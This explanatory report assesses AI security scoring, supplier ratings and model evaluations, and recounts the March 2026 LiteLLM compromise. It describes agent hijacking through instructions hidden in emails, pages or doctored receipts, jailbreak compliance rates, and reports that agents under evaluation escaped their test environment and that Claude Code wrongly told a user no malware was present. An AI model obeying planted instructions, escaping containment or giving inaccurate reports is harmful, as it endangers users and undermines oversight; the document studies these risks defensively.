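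The factor ratings depend heavily on the assessor's judgment. In the memory example, a disgruntled employee plants false information in a database that a public relations agent consults. The flaw scores 8.9, at the top of the High band, and raising any one factor by half a point would bring it to 9.1, which is Critical. But the rating for self-modification already looks too high. OWASP gives it full marks because the agent retrieves the planted text, although retrieving text isn't the same as an agent changing its own tools or code. Rating that factor 0 would lower the score to 8.4.

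The goal example has a similar problem. It also gets full marks for self-modification, because the agent "updates its own goal state". Under the scoring guide, an agent that can change only its own prompts or configuration gets 0.5, which seems a closer match. Using 0.5 would lower the example's score from 7.1 (High) to 6.7 (Medium).

In the impersonation example, a criminal uses an AI-generated likeness to extort a chief executive, and OWASP rates the criminal's agent. The usual advice to restrict the agent doesn't help the victim, who doesn't control it.

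### What mitigation does to the score

In the library example, the mitigation factor changes the score far more than the ten factors combined. Partial mitigation lowers the score from 9.7 to 8.1, and strong mitigation lowers it to 6.5. That is below the flaw's CVSS score of 9.3, although OWASP calls that score a "baseline risk floor".

It is reasonable for a well-defended system to score lower, because a CVSS base score ignores an organisation's own defences. But the mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, not just the uplift, so a strongly mitigated flaw can score at most 6.7. No such flaw can be rated High, however bad it would be if the mitigation failed. All ten examples in the table become Medium, so a company that reviews only High and Critical findings would stop reviewing them.

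The insurer could also count one safeguard in two places. Suppose the flaw that lets customers open false claims has a CVSS score of 6.9 and the chatbot has a factor sum of 4, both made-up figures. The AIVSS score is 8.1. The insurer then requires an employee to approve each claim. If it counts this by reducing the autonomy factor from 1 to 0, the score falls to 7.8, which is still High. If it counts the approval as strong mitigation instead, the score falls to 5.4. Doing both lowers the score to 5.2. OWASP doesn't specify which is right, and an organisation under pressure to launch would have an incentive to choose the lowest score.

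### OWASP's replies

OWASP's document addresses some of these objections by describing AIVSS scores as ordinal, meaning that they rank flaws without measuring the distance between them. The difference in harm between a 5 and a 6 may not equal the difference between a 9 and a 10. Users should therefore not average scores across findings, and should treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equivalent because both are Critical.

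This advice is good, and it addresses false precision within a band. But it makes the band edges more important, because OWASP also says that the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 is meaningful. Half a point on one factor can move a flaw across an edge, as in the memory example. The advice also leaves seven of the ten examples tied for first place. The formula has a separate problem: it adds ten ordinal ratings, which assumes that half a point of opacity matters exactly as much as half a point of autonomy.

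OWASP says that 0.67 is a provisional value for mitigation, agreed by the framework's designers, and that it will adjust the value as organisations report how well their safeguards work. It says it didn't set the value lower because agents can behave in ways that tested safeguards don't anticipate. That is a reason to limit the credit given for mitigation, but it doesn't explain why strong mitigation should make a High score impossible.

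OWASP also surveyed the project's contributors in December 2025 and presents the results as "an external validation signal". The contributors ranked access control as the most severe of the ten risks, with critical systems and goal manipulation close behind, and put cascading failures near the bottom. In the worked examples, goal manipulation has the lowest score and cascading failures rank fifth. The survey provides little validation, since it polled the project's own contributors and still produced a different order. The mismatch doesn't prove the formula wrong, because each example covers a single scenario and the one for goal manipulation is mild.

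### How far assessors agree

AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, and trained people often disagree on what that score should be. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to each score four flaws with version 3.1. For a flaw in Google Chrome that a malicious website could exploit, about 70% said the attack came over the network and 30% said it was local. For an attack that stores harmful code on a web page to target visitors, 58% said a user had to take part. Agreement on that question measured 0.02, where 1 is perfect.

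Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the same flaws, and 68% of them put at least one in a different severity band. Overall, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%) changed band. Years of experience made no difference. People who consulted the CVSS documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read it.

CVSS 4.0 may have made scores slightly more consistent by replacing a metric called Scope with separate ratings for damage to other systems. Participants in the 2023 study split about 60 to 40 on Scope, whatever the flaw. A single organisation can also score consistently. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (2026) compared the version 3.1 scores that organisations gave to flaws with identical descriptions, and found little disagreement among Oracle's.

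CVSS 4.0 still includes whether a user has to take part, and OWASP seems to get this wrong in the goal example. It records active user interaction because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue", but Wunder and colleagues note that the metric refers to a human user other than the attacker. Correcting the entry would raise the example's score of 2.1, the lowest in the table.

AIVSS adds ten more judgements to these eleven. Final scores may still look more consistent than CVSS scores, because the formula shrinks the differences between them. Two assessors who gave a flaw CVSS scores of 6.5 and 8.5 would get final scores of 9.0 and 9.6 for an agent with a factor sum of 7.5. Both would rate the flaw Critical while still disagreeing about its CVSS score.

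The only published test of whether raters agree on AIVSS scores seems to be in *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026). The paper lists 48 threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for letting AI agents shop and pay on people's behalf, and scores them with AIVSS 0.5. Eight raters scored a selection of these threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings (92.5%) fell in the same band as the researchers' own.

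That is much better agreement than the CVSS studies found, but it may overstate the method's reliability. Only eight of the 48 threats reached the High band. If the selected threats had a similar share of High scores and most of the rest were Medium, a rater who answered "Medium" every time would have matched more than 80% of the bands. Aviv and colleagues also made their scoring rules stricter than OWASP's examples. For instance, they gave points for self-modification only where an agent could change things like its own code, prompt or tools while running. Rules like this probably improve agreement, and OWASP could adopt them.

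The test also doesn't carry over to version 0.8, which has a different formula. Version 0.5 took a plain average:

AIVSS 0.5 = (CVSS + factor sum) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier × mitigation factor

One of the payment threats is the reuse of a customer's authorisation for a second purchase. It has a CVSS score of 8.9, which is High, and a factor sum of 4. Under version 0.5 its score drops to 6.3, which is Medium, because the agent scores low on most factors. Version 0.8 fixes this problem, since its uplift can never lower a score, and the same numbers give 9.3, which is Critical. The comparison is approximate because one of the ten factors has changed. Still, the move from Medium to Critical shows how much the band depends on the designers' choices, and nobody seems to have checked either formula against actual harm.

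### Decision trees and forecasts of attack

Instead of scoring severity, some security teams use a decision tree called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) to decide how to respond to a flaw. The best-known version comes from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes the tree's four questions, which the insurer could answer for the false-claims flaw as follows.

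| Question | Possible answers | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone exploiting it? | No evidence; public demonstration or well-known method; active attacks | Well-known method, since manipulating chatbots with text is familiar |
| How much control does it give? | Partial; total | Partial |
| Can attackers automate it? | No; yes | Yes, a script can send the message |
| How much would it hurt the organisation's work and people's well-being? | Low; medium; high | Medium, since the chatbot supports the business but isn't essential to it |

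The 36 possible combinations of answers lead to four labels. "Track" and "Track*" both mean fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, but "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual, and "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing it as soon as possible. People who disagree about a label can see which answer they disagree about. With an AIVSS score of 8.1, they would have to work back through 21 separate judgements and two multipliers to find out.

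Unlike CVSS base scores, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. It applies machine learning to information such as the flaw's age, online mentions and published exploit code, and its estimates change daily. EPSS doesn't account for how much damage an attack would do or how a particular organisation has protected itself. It covers only publicly catalogued flaws, so it could help with the software that runs the chatbot but not with a weakness in the insurer's own system prompt.

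Koscinski and colleagues compared CVSS, SSVC, EPSS and a fourth system on 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed over four months. The systems hardly agreed, even on which flaws should rank highest. Some disagreement is natural, because a severe flaw can still be unlikely to attract attackers. More worryingly, of the flaws that attackers went on to exploit, fewer than 20% had received an EPSS probability above 50% at any time before CISA confirmed the attacks. The 50% threshold is demanding, since most companies would hurry to fix a flaw with a 20% chance of attack within a month. Still, a low EPSS score is a poor reason to leave a serious flaw unfixed.

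The same study found that systems with a few broad categories put so many flaws in each that it was hard to decide which to fix first. SSVC, which has only four labels, shares this weakness. The problem is likely to be worse in AIVSS if real agents resemble the examples, because most flaws would fall in one band and users are instructed not to rank them within it.

OWASP is drafting SSVC decision trees for agents and intends people to use them alongside AIVSS bands. *AAGATE* (2025) describes a platform that combines the two methods in a similar way. It scores an agent's incidents with AIVSS, then chooses a response with an SSVC-style tree. If the tree takes the bands as input, however, a difference of half a point on one factor could move a flaw into the Critical band and change the response.

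The insurer might find the ten factors more useful than the score they produce. Assessing the chatbot against them would raise practical questions, such as whether it needs to open claims without approval and whether anyone could later reconstruct why it opened one. Engineers can act on the answers without calculating a score, and use the SSVC questions to decide how soon to act.

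## How suppliers of AI are rated

The insurer can assess its own chatbot because its engineers can open the files and see which tools the chatbot has. If a twelve-person supplier ran the chatbot instead, it would hold the model, the system prompt and the customers' conversations, so the insurer would have to assess the supplier.

Most buyers start by sending the supplier a questionnaire, and they may also request a certificate or an auditor's report on its security. The vendor GLACIS (2026) says one standard questionnaire, the SIG, has more than 600 questions in 21 risk categories and has included a section on AI since 2024. The answers can cover things outsiders can't see, such as which employees may read customers' conversations. But they depend on the knowledge and honesty of whoever fills in the form, and a small company may know very little about how someone else trained the model it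 uses. *Niche AI tools pose major cybersecurity risk to infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) reports the security firm TrendAI's view that vetting processes were not designed with obscure AI services in mind.

A yearly review also misses model changes made between reviews. The Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and, according to NIST, followed it with GLM-5.3 on 14 August. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning known software flaws into working attacks, a US government centre scored the older model at 21.4%. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports 54.4% for the newer one. The scores may not be directly comparable, so the size of the jump is uncertain. A supplier that passed its review in July could have switched models in August, and its answers about the old model would have stayed on file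 until the following summer. A contract that requires notice of model changes would help more than a longer questionnaire.

### How a firm grades a company from outside

A rating firm works from what a supplier exposes to the internet, so it doesn't need the supplier's cooperation. It typically starts with the supplier's web address and uses domain registrations, address records and security certificates to find other servers that seem to belong to the supplier. Mistakes at this step carry through to the grade. For example, if the supplier rents space on a shared server, the firm could blame it for another customer's infected software.

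The firm's software then connects to each server, records the program names and versions given in the response, and compares them with public lists of known flaws. It also checks the settings that stop outsiders from forging the supplier's email, and searches collections of stolen passwords for the supplier's addresses. A formula weights the findings and turns them into a grade. Black Kite, which sells such ratings, used its grades and related signals to describe the security of about 200,000 organisations in a report on breaches in 2025.

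These ratings can decide whether a company gets insurance. *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026) reports that several cyber insurers use Black Kite's data, and that some set a threshold score for offering cover.

### What Black Kite found at 18,160 AI suppliers

In November 2026 Black Kite published the results of scanning 18,160 companies that have AI at the core of their product. Of these, 8,612 have ten or fewer employees. The scan left out ordinary software companies that have added an AI feature. The results therefore describe AI start-ups better than they describe the large companies from which many organisations buy AI.

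| Finding | Share of suppliers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Critical unpatched flaw | 34.2% | Whether an attacker could use it |
| Flaw that attackers are known to have used somewhere | 9.8% | Whether anyone has used it against this supplier |
| Weak protection against forged email | 61.7% | Whether anyone has forged any |
| Employee logins in records stolen by malware | 6.8% | Whether the passwords still work |
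| Links to botnets (networks of hijacked computers) | 6.5% | Whether the infected machine is the supplier's |
| Unusual network traffic | 44.3% | Whether the traffic has an innocent cause |
| High susceptibility to ransomware, on Black Kite's own measure | 29.7% | Whether an attack is likely |

For the 34.2% figure, Black Kite counted a vulnerability when a supplier's system appeared to run a software version known to have a critical one. It did not test whether the vulnerability could be exploited. A supplier can also copy a fix into an old version without changing the version number, and an outside scan wouldn't detect the fix. Ferhat Dikbiyik, Black Kite's research chief, told Hinton that a finding was "potential exposure, not a confirmed hole".

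Black Kite directly tested suppliers for Rapid Reset, a flaw that lets attackers knock a website offline, but only if the site has the HTTP/2 feature switched on. Based on version numbers, 2,902 suppliers appeared to have the flaw. The tests confirmed it at 963 and found HTTP/2 switched off at 1,059. Black Kite couldn't tell whether the other 880 had the flaw because they were behind content delivery networks, which answer visitors on a site's behalf.

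Of the 2,022 suppliers it could check, 48% were exposed. If the critical flaws were confirmed at the same rate, the 34.2% figure would fall to about 16%. The real rate could easily be higher, because most flaws don't depend on one optional feature, and Dikbiyik called Rapid Reset "the stricter case". But he did not describe a similar test for the other findings.

Without Rapid Reset, the share of suppliers with a flaw that attackers are known to have used (the second row) also falls, from 9.8% to 5.5%. The difference matters to a buyer who mainly fears a leak, because Rapid Reset takes services offline without exposing data.

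Black Kite's other research suggests that a count of critical flaws is an imprecise measure. In May, Black Kite (2026) reported that of more than 48,000 software flaws published in 2025, only 58 were real threats to companies' supply chains that outsiders could find and exploit. A supplier may therefore be among the 34.2% because of a flaw that Black Kite's researchers would not treat as urgent.

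The figure also lacks a comparison with similar firms outside AI, so it doesn't show that AI suppliers are worse than other companies. Dikbiyik himself says the AI supply chain is failing in ordinary ways. Results also depend heavily on what a study looks for. *65% of the Forbes AI 50 List Leaked Sensitive Information* (Alger, 2025) reports that Wiz found leaks at nearly two-thirds of a group of leading private AI companies.

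### Why large suppliers look worse

Stolen logins turned up at 1.7% of suppliers with ten or fewer employees, 47.3% of those with 251 to 1,000, and 60% of those with more than 1,000. A company is counted if malware has stolen even one employee's login, so a large supplier is more likely to be counted even if it is no more careless than a small one.

Suppose the smallest companies average five employees and everyone runs the same risk. The 1.7% figure then implies a risk of about 0.34% per person. For a company of 500, the chance of at least one stolen login would be:

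1 − (1 − 0.0034)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

That is well above the 47.3% Black Kite found, so large suppliers may be more careful per employee. Dikbiyik accepted that bigger companies have more machines to infect and said Black Kite had not analysed the data per employee.

Stolen logins were most common at cloud solution providers (19.9%) and at data and labelling companies (13.9%), compared with 4.1% at model and platform developers. The report attributes this to how deeply some suppliers work inside customers' systems. Size could also explain part of the pattern if those suppliers tend to be larger. Customers still have good reason to ask such a supplier about its passwords, because a thief who has one could reach them too.

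### Whether a bad grade predicts a breach

A scan on one date can't show whether the flagged companies later have more breaches. There is some indirect evidence that patching matters. Tenable's *How much cyber risk does AI create for organizations?* cites Verizon's 2026 breach report, which found that 31% of breaches start with an unpatched flaw. But a buyer needs to know what share of flagged suppliers will have a breach, which this figure doesn't measure.

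A rough calculation connects the two. Take 10,000 suppliers, of which 3,420 have a flag for a critical flaw, and suppose that 100 of the 10,000 have a breach in a year (a made-up figure). Suppose also that 31 of the breaches start with an unpatched flaw, all of them at flagged suppliers, and that the other 69 strike at random:

flagged: (31 + 0.342 × 69) ÷ 3,420 = 1.6%

not flagged: (0.658 × 69) ÷ 6,580 = 0.7%

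On these assumptions, a flagged supplier is about 2.3 times as likely to have a breach, which is useful when choosing between two similar companies. But more than 98% of flagged suppliers would not have a breach during the year. The real ratio could be lower, because scans miss some flaws and flag others that are already fixed. It could be higher if companies that neglect updates also neglect other security measures.

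Black Kite seems to have the records to test whether its grades predict breaches. Its report on 2025 covers 136 suppliers with verified breaches as well as the 200,000 organisations. Black Kite could compare the grades the 136 had before their breaches with those of companies of similar size. Later grades wouldn't work, since news of a breach might itself lower a grade. Insurers could run the same test on their claims, although an insurer that turns away companies with low scores never learns how many of them would have claimed. No insurer appears to have published such a comparison for AI suppliers, so outsiders can't tell whether the thresholds are set at the right level.

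Even a grade that predicted break-ins well would miss much of what could go wrong with the insurer's chatbot. An outside scan can't show what data went into the model, which employees can read the conversations, whether a customer can talk the chatbot into opening a false claim, or how well a supplier contains its own experiments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems.

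Grading companies separately can also hide a weakness they share. Black Kite found 93 AI companies with a known exploited flaw in n8n, a tool for automating work. Such tools store the passwords that connect AI to other systems. An insurer with three well-graded suppliers could find that all three depend on the same tool or software package. Mercor's customers discovered this kind of dependence when an attack on the LiteLLM package reached them through Mercor.

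### Testing the product: the DeepSeek evaluation

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests suppliers' models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared them with four US models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private.

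The most relevant result for the insurer is on agent hijacking, which CAISI describes as hiding instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. A customer could try this on the insurer's chatbot with a doctored hotel receipt. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than agents based on US frontier models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

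A company deciding whether to let an agent open claims needs to know the attack success rates as well as the ratio between them. If 12% of attacks succeed against one model and 1% against its rival, the weaker model might be manageable with human approval. If the rates are 60% and 5%, the ratio is the same, but the weaker model probably isn't manageable even with approval.

CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the US models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. One US model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average.

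The announcement combined these measurements with political claims. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, said the report clearly showed that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. But according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates*, CAISI said that including a model in the report did not imply endorsement and that its measurements had known methodological limitations.

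In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford calls the evaluation a political hit piece. He has a stake in the argument because he makes AI models without the usual restrictions, but he has a point about the difference between a model and a service. People who use DeepSeek's app send their prompts to servers in China, while those who download the weights and run them at home don't. Hartford accuses NIST of blurring the two. He also notes that the evaluation has no evidence of a backdoor. Under the four kinds of bad model, CAISI showed that DeepSeek's were easy to manipulate, but it didn't show that anyone had tampered with them.

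Some of his other objections are weaker. He says CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, which overlooks gpt-oss. He also invites readers to run the weights locally and use network tools to confirm that there is no traffic. That would be reassuring for a chatbot that only writes text, but an agent can send data out through its tools, and hijacking works by getting it to do so. A trained backdoor could also stay inactive during the test and act later.

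Hartford is partly right to object to private benchmarks, because outsiders can't reproduce the results. But keeping the questions private also stops developers from training a model on them. CAISI (2026) evaluated a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and found that it matched US models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. On CAISI's own set, which includes non-public tests, it matched a US model about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its set in advance, so it could not pick benchmarks to suit the result.

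### Later tests

The V4 Pro evaluation also reversed the 2025 report's finding on cost. DeepSeek's model was cheaper than the closest US equivalent on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The evaluation covered capability and cost but not security, so it couldn't show whether DeepSeek had fixed the hijacking problem.

CAISI assessed security again in July 2026, this time for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a simulated office in which an agent handles emails, calendar events and documents. The testers hid attacks in this material to get the agent to carry out four malicious tasks. Before the real test, they used a practice set to choose the best of 31 publicly available attacks for each combination of model, task and hiding place, as a serious attacker might.

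None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that keeps devising new attacks for a particular model. GLM-5.2 seemed to withstand more of these than other open-weight models from any country, but fewer than the closed US models. A perfect score against known attacks is therefore encouraging but doesn't make a model secure. The result also shows why a supplier's nationality is a poor substitute for testing its product.

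Its safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused in ten tasks that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biological questions than the US models did.

CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers. It warns that tests through a supplier's online service may give different results, especially on security, because the hosting company may add its own filters or instructions. The insurer would therefore need to test its supplier's actual chatbot, preferably including doctored receipts among the test inputs.

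ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a Chinese research institute, evaluated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). CAICT rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk and nine as medium risk. These results could be a useful check on CAISI's, since the two testers face different political pressures, but CAICT anonymised most of what it reported, so buyers can't tell which models to avoid.

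### A legal judgement: the Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also legally designate a supplier as a risk. In 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of its Claude models and defence contractors' use of them for Pentagon work.

The dispute grew out of negotiations over how the Pentagon could use Claude. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, and they could not agree.

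The department relied on two separate legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts, with opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found one designation unlawful. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that the judge saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation".

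On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation, two to one. Anthropic had argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had enough grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk covered by the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic said it disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review.

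Whether this was a finding about security depends on how broadly one defines security. The reported disagreement was about what the military could do with Claude, not about a backdoor, a leak or a badly protected server. The department's position still has a security argument behind it, because an army that builds a model into its systems needs to know that the supplier won't restrict it at a critical moment, and loss of availability is one of the three kinds of damage that CVSS rates. But the same argument could apply to any supplier that puts conditions on the use of its product. The majority also asked whether the department had enough grounds for its conclusion, which is an easier test to pass than whether the conclusion was right.

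The trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) objects that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their status. A contractor can patch a server or replace a leaked password, but it can't easily predict which disagreement with a customer will lead to a designation.

CAISI, another part of the same government, had treated Anthropic's technology quite differently. It used Opus 4 as one of the US models against which DeepSeek's looked insecure, and it compared GLM-5.2 with later Anthropic models. The two judgements are compatible, because a model can be hard to hijack and still come with terms that a customer won't accept. A defence contractor has to follow the designation for its Pentagon work. If the insurer's supplier runs its chatbot on Claude, the insurer would learn almost nothing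 from the designation about whether a customer could obtain somebody else's policy.

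## The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

Even a company that picks its suppliers carefully depends on software that none of them wrote. LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets a program send requests to more than 100 AI models through one interface, so whoever runs the insurer's chatbot might well use it. LiteLLM needs a key, a secret code that works like a password, for each AI service it connects to. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two versions of LiteLLM that stole keys and passwords from machines that installed them.

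### From a security scanner to two malicious releases

The attack began with Trivy, an open-source tool that checks software for security flaws. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers stole a privileged access token from Trivy's automated build system in late February. The Trivy team replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, and on 19 March attackers used the remaining ones to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels for the add-on that runs Trivy on GitHub, so projects set to use an old, trusted version got malicious code instead. The scans still produced normal results, while the malware copied any secrets it could find.

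LiteLLM's developers ran the scanner Trivy in their build process. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes three weaknesses in that process. The developers had not pinned Trivy to a known version, so the build system could fetch the malicious one. Every build step shared one environment. That environment held the long-lived keys for publishing LiteLLM, so Trivy could read them.

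At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, someone uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, Python's public package registry. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later. Neither had a matching release on GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its public code. This suggests the attacker uploaded them directly to PyPI with a stolen key.

The uploads are well documented, but the link to Trivy is partly an inference. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, call it their "present understanding", while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states it as fact. In August, The Hacker News (2026) found that published accounts still differed on the last step. The security firm CloudSEK had written that the poisoned build published the releases, but it told the outlet that the accounts covered different stages of one attack. The attacker's identity is less certain. The Trivy malware contained the name of a criminal group, TeamPCP. Aqua Security considers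 the group a plausible culprit but accepts that the name could be a false flag.

### How long the releases were available

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the exposure as about 40 minutes, a figure that news reports were still repeating in August. It is almost certainly too low. An engineer at the AI company FutureSearch downloaded a fresh copy of 1.82.8 from PyPI at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload, according to FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026). PyPI measured 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when it blocked further downloads, which puts the quarantine at about 13:11. An alert from NHS Digital (2026) puts it at 13:38.

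PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions, or about 780 a minute. People and automated systems normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so the share that took the newest version without question was roughly:

780 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 46%

The number of victims is unknown, because an automated build system may download the same package many times a day.

### How a bug exposed the malware

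The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded a particular part of LiteLLM. In 1.82.8 it also ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if nothing used LiteLLM. The code collected cloud and database passwords, login keys for other servers, and keys for AI services, then sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

A bug in the second version made the malware start a new copy of Python, which started the malware again, and so on. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how this crashed the engineer's laptop. He had seen 11,000 processes running and asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to investigate. It first attributed the processes to its own normal activity and told him there was no malware. He kept pressing and found the malicious file 27 minutes after he started looking. By 12:02 he had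 emailed PyPI and published a warning.

PyPI received 13 user reports. Meanwhile, the attacker used a compromised GitHub account to close the public discussion of the problem, according to Proulx (2026). Without the bug, the malware would probably have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### Mercor and its customers

The best-known victim is Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion that recruits experts to produce training data. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 April that Mercor had confirmed a LiteLLM-linked breach that may have exposed company and user data. Mercor's customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

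The effect on those customers is much less certain. Reports that their datasets and details of secret projects had leaked were unconfirmed, according to Fortune. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed the theft and offered 4 terabytes of data for auction, according to BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise* (2026). Data Phoenix notes that Mercor declined to confirm whether that claim was connected to LiteLLM. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that Meta halted its work with Mercor. The security company Halborn (2026) links the leak to unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos model, but this is also unconfirmed.

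### Why the 2,500 organisations mostly point to Trivy

Mercor called itself "one of thousands" of affected companies. In August, a CloudSEK dataset of about 434,000 stolen files seemed to support this, as it pointed to more than 2,500 organisations. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), also AI-generated, presented these figures as 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines "impacted" by the attack.

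The Hacker News warned that the totals were not a count of victims. A match means that a stolen file seems to have come from an organisation's systems, but doesn't show that anyone used the keys in it. One pipeline could also produce many files.

The file dates are a bigger problem for the headline. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) examined 2,188 of the organisations and found that 2,085 of them (95%) had files in the dataset from before 24 March, the day the malicious LiteLLM releases appeared. The earliest file dates from 18 minutes after the malicious Trivy build. Nearly all these organisations therefore seem to have lost data through Trivy first, though some may also have installed the malicious LiteLLM releases. The other 103 first appear in the dataset on 24 March. The dataset is only a sample, so the number of LiteLLM victims could be higher.

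CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to break into a European Commission cloud account. SOCRadar also cites a confirmed ransomware attack that used credentials stolen in the same campaign.

### The day before and the day after

Suppose the insurer had used every method of checking models, suppliers and components on 23 March, and again on 25 March.

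| Method | 23 March | 25 March |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of model files | No warning | No warning |
| Popularity score | Very high | Very high |
| Supplier rating | No sign of the coming attack | An incident at LiteLLM, but not which suppliers had installed it |
| List of components | LiteLLM is in use | A match, if the list includes what each machine installed on 24 March |
| Severity score | 9.4 for Trivy | 9.4 for Trivy, and a malware alert for LiteLLM |

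A scan of model files would have missed the attack on both days because the malware was in a software package. The insurer could have lost its keys even if all its model files were clean safetensors files.

A popularity score would have been misleading for LiteLLM, which had 40,200 stars on GitHub and 95 million downloads in the previous month, according to NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026). The attackers put their code into a package that people already trusted, and its popularity gave them more victims. A popularity score helps against malware in new packages. PyPI explains that most malware on the registry arrives this way, often under names that imitate well-known packages.

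A supplier rating based on an outside scan wouldn't have shown that LiteLLM's build system fetched an unpinned scanner. The rating firm UpGuard later rated the incident's severity as high in *LiteLLM Investigating Cyberattack* (2026). That would have helped a company that knew it used LiteLLM, but a customer of Mercor would first have had to know that Mercor used it.

A list of components works by matching names and versions against public alerts. OSV (2026), a database of software flaws, published its LiteLLM alert at 16:15 UTC on 24 March, more than five and a half hours after the first upload and after PyPI had deleted the releases. The list could therefore have helped the insurer clean up after the attack, but not avoid it.

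Trivy is the exception. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) rates the severity of the scanner's compromise at 9.4 out of 10 and was published about 13 hours before the first malicious LiteLLM release. Aqua Security had also issued guidance on 20 March. A list of the tools in LiteLLM's build system could have prompted the project's developers to replace their publishing keys in time. The insurer's own list probably wouldn't have included Trivy, because the scanner helps build LiteLLM but isn't part of the finished package.

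### What the severity score leaves out

The severity score of 9.4 is high enough, and by August the official record for the Trivy flaw also listed the malicious LiteLLM versions. But the score measures severity rather than risk, so it is the same for a test laptop with one AI key as for a server with keys to three AI services, the policy database and the insurer's cloud account.

It also comes too late to set priorities. On 23 March there was no malicious LiteLLM release to score, but the insurer could already have listed the keys that LiteLLM could read. It could have used that list to prioritize the server, given LiteLLM its own keys with low spending limits, and moved the cloud password elsewhere.

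Prashant Kumar, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint, said in a report quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) that a single compromise exposed credentials for OpenAI, Anthropic and Azure together. That is true only where all those credentials are on the same machine, which is common because LiteLLM is made for connecting to several services.

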